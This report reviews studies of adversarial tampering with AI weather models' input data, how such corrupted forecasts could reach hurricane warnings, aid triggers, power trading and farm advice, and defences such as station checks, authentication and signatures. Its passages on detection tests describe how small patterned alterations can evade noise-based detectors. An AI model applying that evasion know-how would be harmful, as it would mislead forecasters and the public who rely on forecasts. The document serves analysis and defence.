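Imgrund and colleagues applied a standard statistical test for extra noise to see whether it could detect the alterations. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal amount of noise is constant and known exactly. For changes just large enough to produce an extreme forecast, the test had about a 3% chance of detecting those aimed at wind or temperature and a 0.2% chance of detecting those aimed at rain. It had at least a 95% chance of detecting most changes made with two older methods, which came from research on images and robots.

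Extra noise is hard to see because independent errors combine as squares. If the usual error is 1 and somebody adds an independent error of 0.1, the total is

√(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005

An added error a tenth as large as the existing one raises the total by only half a per cent. In a real system, the amount of noise varies from day to day, which would hide such a rise.

The paper doesn't report how often the test would flag unaltered data. A test for extra noise should flag noisier data at least as often as clean data. If the researchers used one threshold throughout, the false-alarm rate was therefore at most 0.2%, or no more than one false alarm every four months at four analyses a day. A centre could probably tolerate more false alarms, and a looser threshold would catch more alterations, though perhaps not many more.

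A greater weakness is that the test measured only the amount of noise, whereas the alterations had to form a particular pattern to affect the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is "not a viable approach", but their results support only the conclusion that measuring the amount of noise is not enough. They themselves suggest that checks for physical inconsistency might work better.

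Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) at Chiba University later found signs of such inconsistency while studying whether people could one day reduce extreme rain by altering the weather. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, they ran an adapted version of the Berlin method on GenCast for 219 extreme-rain events from 2022. The forecast rain almost vanished from the target areas, so a second group has reproduced the basic effect, although over a shorter forecast range and with changes to fewer variables.

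In several cases, including ones in India and Mozambique, the rain disappeared without any increase nearby. Ueyama and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because moisture that doesn't fall in one place should usually turn up elsewhere. Their own method reduced the rain less but moved some of it to neighbouring areas. They were proposing a replacement for the older method, so they had a reason to stress its faults. Still, a centre could check for missing moisture, which the test for extra noise did not cover.

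### Tests on other models

In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues tested FourCastNet, an AI model from 2022. They altered its starting data to try to make its one-day temperature forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. In their example, the altered forecast was closer to that false target than to the real temperatures. Changing only the temperature near the ground worked almost as well as changing all 20 of the model's variables.

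A test that changed the starting data only over South America was less successful. The forecast changed there and stayed the same elsewhere, but the new temperatures did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model mixes air from neighbouring areas and so dilutes a local change. They looked mainly at temperature and did not test storms.

They had no detection test, and instead compared the size of their changes with random noise that barely affects FourCastNet's forecasts. The temperature-only change was 57% as large as the noise overall, and the regional change 11%. These figures make the changes look smaller than they were, because the noise covered all 20 variables and the first change only one. For each altered value, the ratio is

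0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5

so the typical altered temperature moved two and a half times as far as the noise would have moved it. The regional test covered about 6% of the grid. If it also changed only temperature, the same calculation gives a ratio of about two. In the model's standardised units, the first change was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which for temperature probably means several degrees or more. The study does show that a chosen pattern affects FourCastNet far more than random noise does, but it is weak evidence that such a change would go unnoticed.

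In *FABLE* (2025), Deng, Galib and colleagues at Michigan State University had already steered a smaller regional model's rain and temperature forecasts for chosen places in North America. The older methods they tried often left visible traces in the input data far from the target. Most of the same group then studied tropical cyclones in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025). They altered the starting data for GraphCast forecasts of ten major storms and used standard software to find the storm tracks in the results. The forecast storm followed the false track in about 65% of cases, though a match required only half the points on the track to be within two degrees, or roughly 220 km, of the target.

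Deng and colleagues found that larger shifts in a storm's forecast track were harder to produce. For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, they could erase the storm from the forecast or shift its track by an average of 180 or 240 km. At 480 km, the forecast followed only the first part of the false track. At 755 km, the real storm disappeared but no storm appeared on the false track. They allowed much larger changes to the starting data than Imgrund and colleagues did, and some of the altered values were slightly outside the range found in 285 real cyclones.

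This study also tested a defence, a detector that learned the usual patterns in clean starting data and raised an alarm when new data fitted them poorly. The researchers then adjusted the detector using examples of altered data, always leaving out the storm they would test it on.

| Share of clean data expected to raise an alarm | Alterations caught, original detector | Alterations caught, adjusted detector |
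|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 80% |
| 2% | 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

The 80% rate represents eight of ten storms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the detector flagged 5% of clean data, a centre that makes four analyses a day would average one false alarm every five days. The adjusted detector had been given examples of the same method, so it might do worse against another. The pattern-based detector still caught many alterations, which the noise test could not do. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the alterations in the cyclone study were larger.

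### From an archived analysis to a working forecast

These experiments changed a finished grid of weather data. In an operational system, an outsider could at most affect some of the observations, which then go through quality control and assimilation. Those steps might disrupt a carefully calculated pattern of changes. None of the studies passed altered observations through a real assimilation system, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

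Imgrund and colleagues argue that their limit on noise already allows for this. They reason that about 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analyses, so each has roughly 1% of the influence on average, and they set their limit below that. But data-denial experiments show that some instruments matter far more than others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular satellite. A satellite also doesn't control every variable on the grid. Most satellites supply radiation measurements, which affect wind only indirectly. The limit may therefore allow a realistic amount of change but still permit patterns that no single satellite could produce.

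The protection that assimilation provides may also be temporary. Imgrund and colleagues expect future AI systems to forecast directly from observations, without the assimilation step that their experiment skipped. ECMWF's prototype of such a system, GraphDOP, has not been tested against deliberately altered observations.

All these studies also assumed full knowledge of the forecasting model, which is realistic for the many weather models whose developers publish them. Without that knowledge, finding a harmful change usually takes thousands of trials. Even 1,000 trials would take 500 days on an operational model that starts a forecast every 12 hours. Publishing models greatly benefits research and poorer countries' weather services, and keeping them secret as a defence would sacrifice those benefits.

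Later forecasts would also make a manipulation harder to sustain. A centre that starts a forecast every six hours would produce seven more between a false two-day forecast and the event. Each would use new observations, and forecasters would see the predicted hurricane appear or vanish from one run to the next. The background could still carry part of the alteration into later analyses. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulation would have to last long enough for people to act on it, but they tested only single forecasts.

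### Why physics-based models are harder targets

Mahendran and colleagues state in their white paper for Destination Earth that physics-based models are harder to manipulate. Imgrund and colleagues imply the same when they suggest checking AI forecasts of extreme weather against a physics-based model. That check would be of little use if the same change distorted both forecasts.

The main reason is the work needed to find a harmful change. Even at one-degree resolution, GenCast's starting state contains more than five million values, so testing each one separately would take more than five million forecasts. A neural network's training software can calculate all the effects together, and each run of an AI model also takes far less computing than a run of a physics-based model.

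Mahendran and colleagues conclude that the cost and time make such attacks on physics-based models "unfeasible". That is probably too strong. They note elsewhere that forecasting centres have long had companion models that trace a physics-based forecast's sensitivities back to its starting data, so the obstacles are mostly expense and expertise.

A physics-based model may also respond less to the same change, because an AI model can react to patterns that have no meaning in the real atmosphere. The disappearing rain in the Japanese study suggests that some of GenCast's response was to such patterns. The most direct comparison would be to start a physics-based forecast from one of these altered analyses, but no study appears to have done this.

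Changes to the starting data may carry over only partly from one AI model to another. The starting states that Vonich and Hakim adjusted to improve GraphCast's forecasts helped Pangu-Weather only about a third as much on day four. If harmful changes behave like helpful ones, much of their effect would be specific to one model. But models seem to share some sensitivities. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used the Chinese AI model FuXi to find starting errors that strongly affect five-day forecasts of cyclone tracks, and these errors had more effect than other kinds in both models it examined. A change that exploits a real instability in the atmosphere, rather than a fault in one network, should mislead any good model.

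### The dispute over delaying deployment

Imgrund and colleagues argue that large-scale use of AI weather models should wait until the data sources "can be fully trusted". When they first published this call in April 2025, ECMWF's AIFS had already been operational for about two months, and NOAA introduced its own AI models that December. The centres have therefore not followed the advice, although they still run their physics-based models.

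Mahendran and colleagues are less alarmed. They know of no such attack in operation and expect one to require "substantial expertise and sustained effort". They consider the worst case, a hidden disaster, very unlikely. They recommend monitoring, security testing and voluntary codes of conduct instead of a delay, but they think even the possibility of an attack could damage public trust.

The two papers agree on the facts more than their advice suggests. Like the white paper, Imgrund and colleagues think the attack is probably beyond ordinary criminals and more suited to a state, but neither paper measures the effort required. The white paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiments. ECMWF staff reviewed it and brought expertise, but ECMWF also develops and runs AIFS, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusions.

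The absence of known attacks is only modest evidence of safety, because AI models have been in operational use for less than two years and a successful manipulation could look like an ordinary bad forecast. Past tampering is more informative, because people who falsified readings for money have used much easier methods than calculating a worldwide pattern of small errors. This argument is weaker for a hostile state, which could put in the effort and might want the forecast itself to be wrong.

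On present evidence, the case for a general delay in using AI forecasts until every data source can be fully trusted is weak. Physics-based forecasting has never met that condition either, since it uses the same observations. A delay would certainly deprive people of the more accurate forecasts that AI models often provide, in order to avoid a harm whose probability nobody can estimate well.

The case for keeping physics-based models alongside the AI ones is better. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate, for two reasons. If a centre ran the physics-based model only after an AI model had forecast an extreme event, it would miss a disaster that an attacker had hidden from the AI forecast. Also, a disagreement between the models wouldn't prove that anyone had altered the data, since the AI model might be right. The first objection doesn't apply to ECMWF or NOAA today, because both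 run physics-based forecasts every day whatever the AI models predict. The second is sound, but a forecaster can investigate a disagreement without proof of an attack. However, models disagree so often for innocent reasons that a forecaster might dismiss a disagreement caused by altered data.

### Evidence that would show how serious the risk is

The most useful evidence would come from a forecasting centre testing its whole system in isolation, from incoming observations to finished forecast. If quality control and assimilation removed most of the effect of realistic alterations to one source, the published results would have little relevance to current operations. If much of the effect remained, the case for restricting AI forecasts in high-stakes warnings would be far stronger. The centre would also need to continue the test through several days of new analyses, because a false forecast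 that lasts six hours is much less dangerous than one that lasts until people have to decide whether to evacuate.

Running the same altered analyses through several AI models and a physics-based one would show how well comparing models protects against manipulation. If only the targeted model went wrong, the forecasts that centres already produce every day would provide a good defence. For detectors, the most important missing figure is the false-alarm rate over years of real operational data, including hurricanes and heat waves. Extreme weather is unusual, so a detector might mistake it for manipulation, and one that raised an alarm at every real hurricane would be of little use.

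## How a corrupted forecast would reach decisions

A false weather forecast does harm only if it changes what somebody does. Ordinary forecast errors that reached decision-makers show where a person or a second model could stop a corrupted forecast.

### What a wrong probability costs

Meteorologists often estimate the value of a forecast with the cost–loss model. Suppose a warehouse owner can spend $20,000 on flood protection that would prevent a loss of $100,000. Without protection, the expected loss is the true chance of a flood multiplied by $100,000, so protection is worth buying if that chance is above 20% ($20,000 ÷ $100,000). A false forecast costs the owner extra only if it leads to the worse choice.

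| True chance | Forecast chance | Owner's choice | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | No protection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% | 30% | Protection | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 60% | 30% | Protection | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 21% | 19% | No protection | $21,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |

In the third row, the forecast gives half the true chance of a flood, but the owner protects the warehouse anyway. In the fourth, a tiny error reverses the decision but costs little, because the two choices were almost equally good. A false forecast is expensive when its probability is far from the true one and on the other side of the user's threshold. For this owner, a false flood warning wastes at most $20,000, while a forecast that hides a certain flood costs $80,000.

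These are averages for one user. If 10,000 owners relied on the forecast in the first row, their expected extra cost would total $100 million, and many of them would suffer the loss at the same time.

### Hurricane warnings

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes unusually detailed records of how its forecasts compare with AI models. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 as the first season NHC used AI-based models in real-time operations. That season, Google DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than NHC's official forecast at 12 to 72 hours. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that the model's lead had grown by early September 2026, with errors across the Atlantic and Pacific up to 30% smaller than NHC's at five days.

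The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours, about three hours after the time its starting data describe. Most models finish too late for that deadline, so forecasters use the previous run, shifted so that the storm starts from its observed position and strength. The shift would correct a false starting position but could leave a false direction of travel uncorrected. A run remains usable until it is 12 hours old, so a corrupted one could affect two official forecasts if the next run failed to arrive.

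Forecasters then compare several models and use consensus methods, one of which weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct its biases. This works well against ordinary errors, but a model's good record is not evidence that today's starting data are sound. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says NHC tested the AI models before using them and treats them as guidance alongside its other tools.

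Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026, shows why comparing models may not reveal which one to believe. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models initially forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also had the storm arriving at least 24 hours late, according to HurriLab results cited in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). HurriLab is a weather company whose founder had led NHC's adoption of AI models.

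During Isaias, a forecaster who rejected the AI forecast because the physics-based models disagreed would have made the warning worse. Forecasters therefore have good reason to side with the AI models the next time the two disagree. But if somebody corrupted an AI forecast, disagreement with the physics-based models might be the first sign. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also forecast Isaias well. They start from separate analyses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between models that share an analysis.

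Forecasters can check an AI model's output but usually can't trace how the model produced it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why the model is right makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". They can allow for known weaknesses. ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but showed almost no skill at predicting hurricane strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Forecasters would therefore probably find a false track from that model more persuasive than a false wind speed.

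NHC's preference for changing its track forecasts gradually also gives some protection. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, Google's forecasts jumped back and forth while NHC moved its track steadily east. Google's track was more accurate overall, but sudden reversals make evacuations hard to plan. If only one run were corrupted, NHC's caution would limit that run's effect on the official track. It would help less if the false signal lasted for several runs, and it would also slow the response to a real change.

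Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits its model with helping NHC predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it hit Jamaica in October 2025. The model now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50. More scenarios give a better estimate of rare outcomes, but if all 1,000 start from the same faulty analysis, they can all be wrong.

Hurricane Otis shows what can happen when forecasts miss a disaster, as they did in the simulations where researchers hid real storms from GenCast. Little more than a day before Otis reached Acapulco in October 2023, the official forecast was still for a tropical storm. Otis arrived as a Category 5 hurricane and killed about 50 people. Nobody had tampered with the data, but the models had generally failed to predict the strengthening, so comparing them gave little warning. A reconnaissance aircraft measured much stronger winds on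 the afternoon before landfall, which left people only hours to prepare.

### Aid released by a forecast

The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) agrees in advance what forecast threshold will trigger funding and how aid agencies will spend the money. When a forecast crosses that threshold, an automated process starts the allocation. CERF reports that it allocated $6 million for the Philippines within two minutes of early warning alerts before a super typhoon in November 2025. Cuba received $4 million within four minutes as Hurricane Melissa approached. People have much less time to question a forecast at CERF than at NHC, although staff could still stop aid that agencies had not yet distributed.

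CERF's flood plan for Nigeria releases money if either of two forecasts for the Benue River reaches its threshold. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), part of the European Union's Copernicus programme, must predict a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki, or Google's AI flood model must predict at least 1,195 cubic metres per second at Kangli. The plan can therefore still work if one source is unavailable.

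That rule makes missed floods less likely but false alarms more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model wrongly predicts a flood in 5% of seasons without one and misses 20% of real floods, and that the models' errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed floods |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 5% | 20% |
| Either of two models | 9.75% | 4% |
| Both models must agree | 0.25% | 36% |

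Under the "either" rule, one corrupted forecast could release the money by falsely predicting a flood, but could not block it if the other model predicted a real one. If both models had to agree, one corrupted forecast could block the money by missing a real flood, but could not release it alone. The models' independence is also doubtful, because both use weather data from ECMWF, and a fault there could affect both forecasts at once.

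In September 2025, the GloFAS forecast crossed the threshold that triggered Nigeria's plan, according to WFP, the UN's food agency. Google's AI forecast therefore did not decide that case. Anticipation Hub (2025) reports that government agencies confirmed the forecasts before the United Nations released $7 million to help up to 350,000 people. This was a human check, but the agencies would have needed river readings or another independent source to detect a fault in the forecast data.

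Other aid groups rely on Google's forecasts more directly. The International Rescue Committee included them in the rule that released cash to 3,000 households in Adamawa, the same Nigerian state. In Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*, a specialist at the charity describes automating similar aid in northern Kenya, which previously had no flood forecast data. An AI forecast is especially valuable in such a region, but there may be no second forecast to check it against.

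Forecast-based aid has already failed for ordinary reasons. In November 2024, a forecast of Typhoon Man-yi in the Philippines activated the first stage of a plan, which told agencies to get ready. Agencies needed 72 hours before landfall to deliver aid, but the second stage, which would have released it, did not activate in time. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response* describes how CERF and the agencies redirected $7 million to help people after the storm. The money was still useful, but it came too late to help them prepare.

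In Mozambique, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's flood forecasts to choose villages for cash payments but could not respond in the villages hit hardest. In its account of the pilot, GiveDirectly concluded that future projects need more than one trigger. The payments weren't wasted, because 90% of recipients had lived through a significant flood in the previous year. A false alarm in an aid programme can therefore still help poor households. It would do more harm if it left the programme with no money when a real flood followed.

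### Electricity trading

Most of the people who act on forecasts in electricity markets are traders, and some of them let software buy and sell for them. More than 800 companies bought licences for ECMWF data in 2024, and energy companies held nearly half of those licences, according to Bloomberg's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe's Top Forecaster* (2025). Many customers feed the data into their own AI models, so private forecasts can appear to confirm one another when they share the same source.

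European power exchanges hold a daily auction that sets prices for each quarter-hour of the next day. Bidding closes at noon Central European Time. ECMWF's midnight run reaches traders about six hours after it starts, according to Bloomberg's *A new AI weather model is already changing how energy is traded* (2025). A run that started six hours later and took as long would arrive too late for the auction. Traders can compare the midnight run with forecasts from other centres, but they have little time to find out why one differs.

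After the auction, traders can correct their positions in a market that stays open until shortly before delivery. Suppose a false forecast of strong wind leads a company to sell 100 megawatts for an hour, but its turbines can supply only 60. It has to buy the missing 40 megawatt-hours. If the price has risen by €50 per megawatt-hour since the auction, the mistake costs €2,000. If every wind company used the same false forecast, they would all buy at once and the price would rise much further. Anyone who knew the forecast was false could profit from that rise, but no public case of this is known.

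Grid operators keep reserve power for such errors and have staff on duty at all hours. Reserves can still run short when several things go wrong together. On 8 February 2017, during a heatwave in South Australia, demand was higher than forecast, wind power was lower, and some conventional plants were out of service. The market operator ordered a cut of 100 megawatts to protect the grid. A software fault tripled the cut, and about 90,000 homes and businesses lost power. The weather-related errors were only part of the cause, and a corrupted forecast would probably lead to a blackout only if other things also failed.

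### Advice to farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that designed the messages and tested them with farmers, calls this effort the largest programme of its kind. Researchers compared several models before the season and found that Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS did best. They combined the two with historical rainfall observations from India's weather service, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

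Combining two models protects well against a fault in one, but less well against a fault in ERA5, which both were trained on. The Indian rainfall records are more independent because ERA5 doesn't use them. They would pull an extreme false forecast back towards a normal year, but they contain no information about this year's weather.

India's weather service has since launched its own forecast of when the monsoon will reach each block, a subdivision of a district. Outlook Business reports that the forecast combines AI with physics-based models, comes out every Wednesday, and predicts the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead with an error of about four days. An error of a week could therefore pass as a slightly worse forecast than usual. The next forecast might correct it, but too late for a farmer who had already sown.

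Farmers acted on such forecasts in a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, reported in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024) by Fiona Burlig and colleagues. Those who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who received better news than expected spent more on their crops. A false forecast could therefore lead farmers to leave land unplanted in a good year or spend money on a crop that fails.

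In July 2017, farmers in Beed district, Maharashtra, filed a police complaint against the weather service after sowing crops in the expectation of good rain that didn't come. They accused officials of inflating the forecast to help seed and pesticide companies. The accusation was never proven, but the farmers had no way to tell whether the forecast was an honest mistake or had been deliberately inflated.

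### One instrument or a global forecast

Some decisions, such as the payouts on the Paris temperature bets, depend on a measured value rather than a forecast. A false reading affects these decisions in full, but it usually harms only the people who rely on that instrument, and a second station nearby is a cheap and effective check.

A fault that gets through data assimilation into a global forecast can mislead warehouse owners, aid agencies and power traders on the same day. Users can't check a forecast for next week against a second weather station, so they need a second forecast that starts from different data, or they have to wait for new observations.

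Jamaica's hurricane insurance lies between the two. A bond issued through the World Bank pays the government according to a storm's measured path and central pressure. Nine days after Hurricane Melissa made landfall, an outside company's calculation confirmed that the storm had met the conditions for the full payment of $150 million. That is far slower than CERF's transfers and leaves time to look for mistakes in the measurements.

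The latest bond, issued in May 2026, divides the island and nearby sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The smallest payment is $60 million (30% of $200 million), so a storm whose pressure falls just below the threshold triggers at least that much, while one just above it triggers nothing. A small measurement error can therefore change the payment when the pressure is close to the threshold, but has little effect otherwise. The bond may also not pay for storm damage even when the data are correct. Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica in 2024, but its pressure did not fall low enough to trigger the previous bond.

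Some insurance contracts use ERA5 instead of a weather station. This removes the risk that somebody will tamper with one local instrument, but it exposes many contracts to the same errors in the archive. For example, the correction to ERA5 for autumn 2021 could have changed whether a hypothetical contract with an hourly wind-speed threshold paid out.

### False alarms and trust

A warehouse owner who protects the building whenever the chance of a flood is 20% will see no flood four times out of five. Frequent false alarms can therefore result from using good forecasts sensibly. They also make corruption harder to notice, because another false alarm is not unusual.

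Studies disagree about how much false alarms reduce people's willingness to act. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. They controlled for other differences between places but could not observe whether individuals had ignored a warning.

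JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the people surveyed thought warnings were more accurate than that. The actual false-alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Survey answers may differ from what people do in a storm, so these results don't refute the evidence from casualties.

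*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers received advice each night and decided whether to treat roads against ice. They trusted the advice less and followed it less often when it had produced many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made little difference. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more. A probability lets users apply their own threshold and makes clear that ice usually won't form when the chance is 30%.

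None of these studies involved falsified forecasts, and people may forgive an honest error more easily than a deception. If a falsified flood forecast led some warehouse owners to ignore later warnings, each would lose an average of $10,000 every time a correct forecast gave a 30% chance of flooding. These losses would continue after the forecasting centre had corrected its data.

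## Ways to secure the origin and integrity of the data

A false value can enter the data at the instrument, on the way to the forecasting centre or in an archive, and each needs a different safeguard. In July 2026, after the Paris temperature spikes, MIT Technology Review published *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an opinion article by Monique Kuglitsch, Jesper Dramsch and two colleagues. Dramsch works on AIFS at ECMWF. The article calls for continuous monitoring of weather stations, defences at every stage of an AI model's data pipeline, and a shared duty to pass on warnings about anomalies. It doesn't rank these measures or estimate their cost.

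### Guarding and checking the stations

Fences, locked enclosures and cameras make it harder to reach an instrument without being seen. The expense is easiest to justify at stations whose readings decide bets, insurance payments or officials' careers. Physical barriers work less well against insiders, such as the people who tampered with Linfen's air-quality monitors for the local government.

Regular inspections are better suited to finding lasting faults than brief ones. WMO has long recommended that weather services inspect their main land stations at least every two years. If visits are two years apart, a fault that starts at a random time will have lasted a year on average when the inspector arrives. A routine inspection would almost certainly have missed the 12-minute spike in Paris, although a later visit can still find physical traces.

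Extra instruments at the same site help catch faulty readings faster. NOAA's Climate Reference Network, a group of more than 100 American stations that track long-term change, has three thermometers at each site. If they read 18.0, 18.1 and 22.0 °C, the third is probably faulty. But warm air that reaches all three would raise their readings together, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

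Comparison with neighbouring stations avoids this weakness, and costs little where the stations already exist. Suppose that each station differs from the average for its area by about 1 °C, independently of the others. The difference between one station and the mean of four neighbours then has a standard deviation of

√(1² + 1²/4) ≈ 1.1 °C

A 5 °C spike at one station is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of its daily difference from neighbouring stations, so it can be detected immediately. A lasting error of 1 °C looks normal on any single day, but averaging the differences over more days reduces their random variation, and after about 11 days the error exceeds three standard deviations of the average. In practice, detection would take longer because the differences on successive days are correlated and some stations are always warmer than their neighbours.

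In MIT Technology Review, Kuglitsch and colleagues also call for faster homogenisation, the statistical removal of jumps in the data caused by moved stations or new instruments. Faster software would help, but a small jump can't be distinguished from a change in the weather until enough readings have arrived.

They also warn about small, coordinated changes to many stations. If all five stations in the example read 1 °C too warm, the differences between them stay the same and the comparison doesn't detect the error. The background forecast and satellite data provide a separate check, but a 1 °C departure from the background is ordinary.

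Kuglitsch and colleagues also want people to review questionable data, since people caught the Paris spikes. Software would have to select which observations they review, because someone who checked one observation a second, day and night, would need almost two years to get through the 60 million that ECMWF makes available to its forecasting system each day.

WMO's Data Quality Monitoring System does some of this selection. ECMWF and the national centres of Germany, Japan and the United States report which stations have sent data and how far their readings depart from the background. Regional centres can then ask the country responsible to investigate. This takes little extra work because assimilation already produces the departures. The system is better at finding persistent faults than at stopping a brief false reading before a forecast uses it.

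This monitoring relies on station identifiers. In an example from WMO (2024), a Moroccan station has the identifier 0-504-1-60288, in which 504 is Morocco's country code and 60288 is the local station number. The identifier links each reading to a public database of station locations, instruments and histories. If a weather service replaces a thermometer without updating the database, a correct identifier will link to an incorrect record. An identifier also can't prove where a message came from, because anyone who can write the message can include the identifier.

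### Authenticated navigation signals

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has offered a free authentication service since July 2025. With each navigation message, a satellite sends a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. It broadcasts the key about 30 seconds later, and the receiver uses it to recalculate the code. Before the key is broadcast, a forger has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing a 40-bit code. Once the key is public, the receiver rejects new messages that use it.

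The receiver must also check that the key is genuine. A fixed calculation turns each key into the one before it, and the chain leads back to a starting key that Galileo's operator has signed. Nobody knows how to reverse the calculation, so old keys don't reveal new ones. The receiver also needs its own roughly correct clock, or a forger could replay an old message after its key had become public.

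The service authenticates the satellites' reported orbits and clock settings, but not the arrival times of the signals, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. A transmitter can therefore still mislead the receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them late. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 m to the apparent distance from a satellite. Authentication also does not prevent jamming.

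The European Union already requires the service in new tachographs, which record lorry drivers' working hours. No weather service appears to have announced that its radiosondes use it. The half-minute delay would hardly matter in a two-hour balloon flight, but radiosondes are usually lost after one flight, so any added cost would recur with each launch. If about 800 stations each launch two a day, every extra dollar per radiosonde would add about $584,000 a year worldwide.

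Ground stations with directional antennas can use a cheaper check, which is to measure the direction the radiosonde's signal comes from. If the radiosonde reports a position over Beirut but its signal arrives from another direction, the reported position is probably false.

### Protecting satellite links

The commands a weather satellite receives and the data it sends down both need protection. Space agencies share a standard, Space Data Link Security, that can authenticate them, encrypt them, or do both. Each mission decides whether to use it. An operator may be unable to add this protection after launch, and weather satellites can operate for 15 years or more.

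Encryption also prevents users without the key from reading the data. Many weather satellites broadcast openly so that any country with a suitable antenna can receive the data within minutes. Authentication alone would preserve this access, because it lets receivers detect changes while leaving the data readable.

Neither method helps if the satellite's owner falsifies the data. Mahendran and colleagues consider it "not unthinkable" that a state could manipulate its own weather satellites as part of an attack. The false data would then arrive over a secure link from the correct sender, so only a comparison with other satellites, balloons or forecasts could reveal the problem.

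### How checksums and signatures work

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. The receiver recalculates it to see whether the file has changed. A toy version adds up the digits in a message and keeps the last digit of the total. Suppose station 60288 reports 18.0 °C at 14:00. The digits add up to 38, so the checksum is 8. If the temperature changes to 23.0 °C in transit, the total becomes 34 and the checksum 4, which reveals the change.

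The toy version would miss a change from 18.0 to 81.0. A real method such as SHA-512 turns a file of any size into a 512-bit number, and nobody has found two different files that produce the same number.

A checksum works well against accidental damage, but someone who can replace both the file and its checksum can calculate a new checksum that matches. A digital signature prevents this. The sender uses a private key to turn the checksum into a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

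For a toy example, suppose a weather service publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.

- To sign the checksum 8, the service calculates 8⁷ = 2,097,152, divides it by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2. That is the signature.
- To check it, the receiver calculates 2³ = 8. Dividing by 33 leaves 8, which matches the checksum.

A forger who changes the temperature to 23.0 °C needs a signature for 4 and can't make one without the secret number. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret, but real keys of this type have more than 600 digits.

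A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the reading and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the reading is true. If somebody heats a thermometer, the station sends a false temperature with a valid signature.

If the national weather service signs a reading at its computer centre, the signature can't show whether the reading was altered on its way from the station. A signature made inside the instrument would make such changes detectable, but it would no longer match after the service corrected the reading or converted it to another format. The service would then have to keep the signed original and sign its own version, which would also give a good record of provenance.

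Encrypted connections provide some of the same protection as signatures, and more easily. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises that encryption may be enough in many cases and that signing each message adds complexity and risk. But an encrypted connection protects data only between two computers. In WIS2, WMO's new exchange system, a reading usually travels from a national node to a Global Cache and then to a forecasting centre, so the centre has to trust the cache. If the data were signed, the centre could check the reading without having to trust the cache.

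### What the exchange standard requires

WMO's *WIS2 Notification Message Format (WNM)* lists what a weather service must include when it announces new data through WIS2. It states that WMO's Executive Council approved the format as part of the organisation's binding manual. The table combines this standard with WMO's guide to running WIS2.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Unique message number, publication time, data identifier and download link | Required |
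| Checksum | Recommended if easy to calculate |
| Encrypted download | Recommended; unencrypted links allowed |
| Encrypted connection to a message broker | Preferred |
| Name of the original producer when another country publishes the data | Recommended |
| Digital signature | No field defined |

The checksum's stated purpose is to detect corruption during download, so it is intended as protection against accidents. The standard also includes the sentence "No security considerations have been made for this standard." WMO's companion draft on monitoring messages includes the same sentence and marks the security section as still to be written.

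Some publishers already use the optional checksum. A script from NWP SAF, a European group that develops software for using satellite data in forecasts, adds a SHA-512 checksum to notices about data from American and European satellites. There appears to be no public count of how many national nodes do the same.

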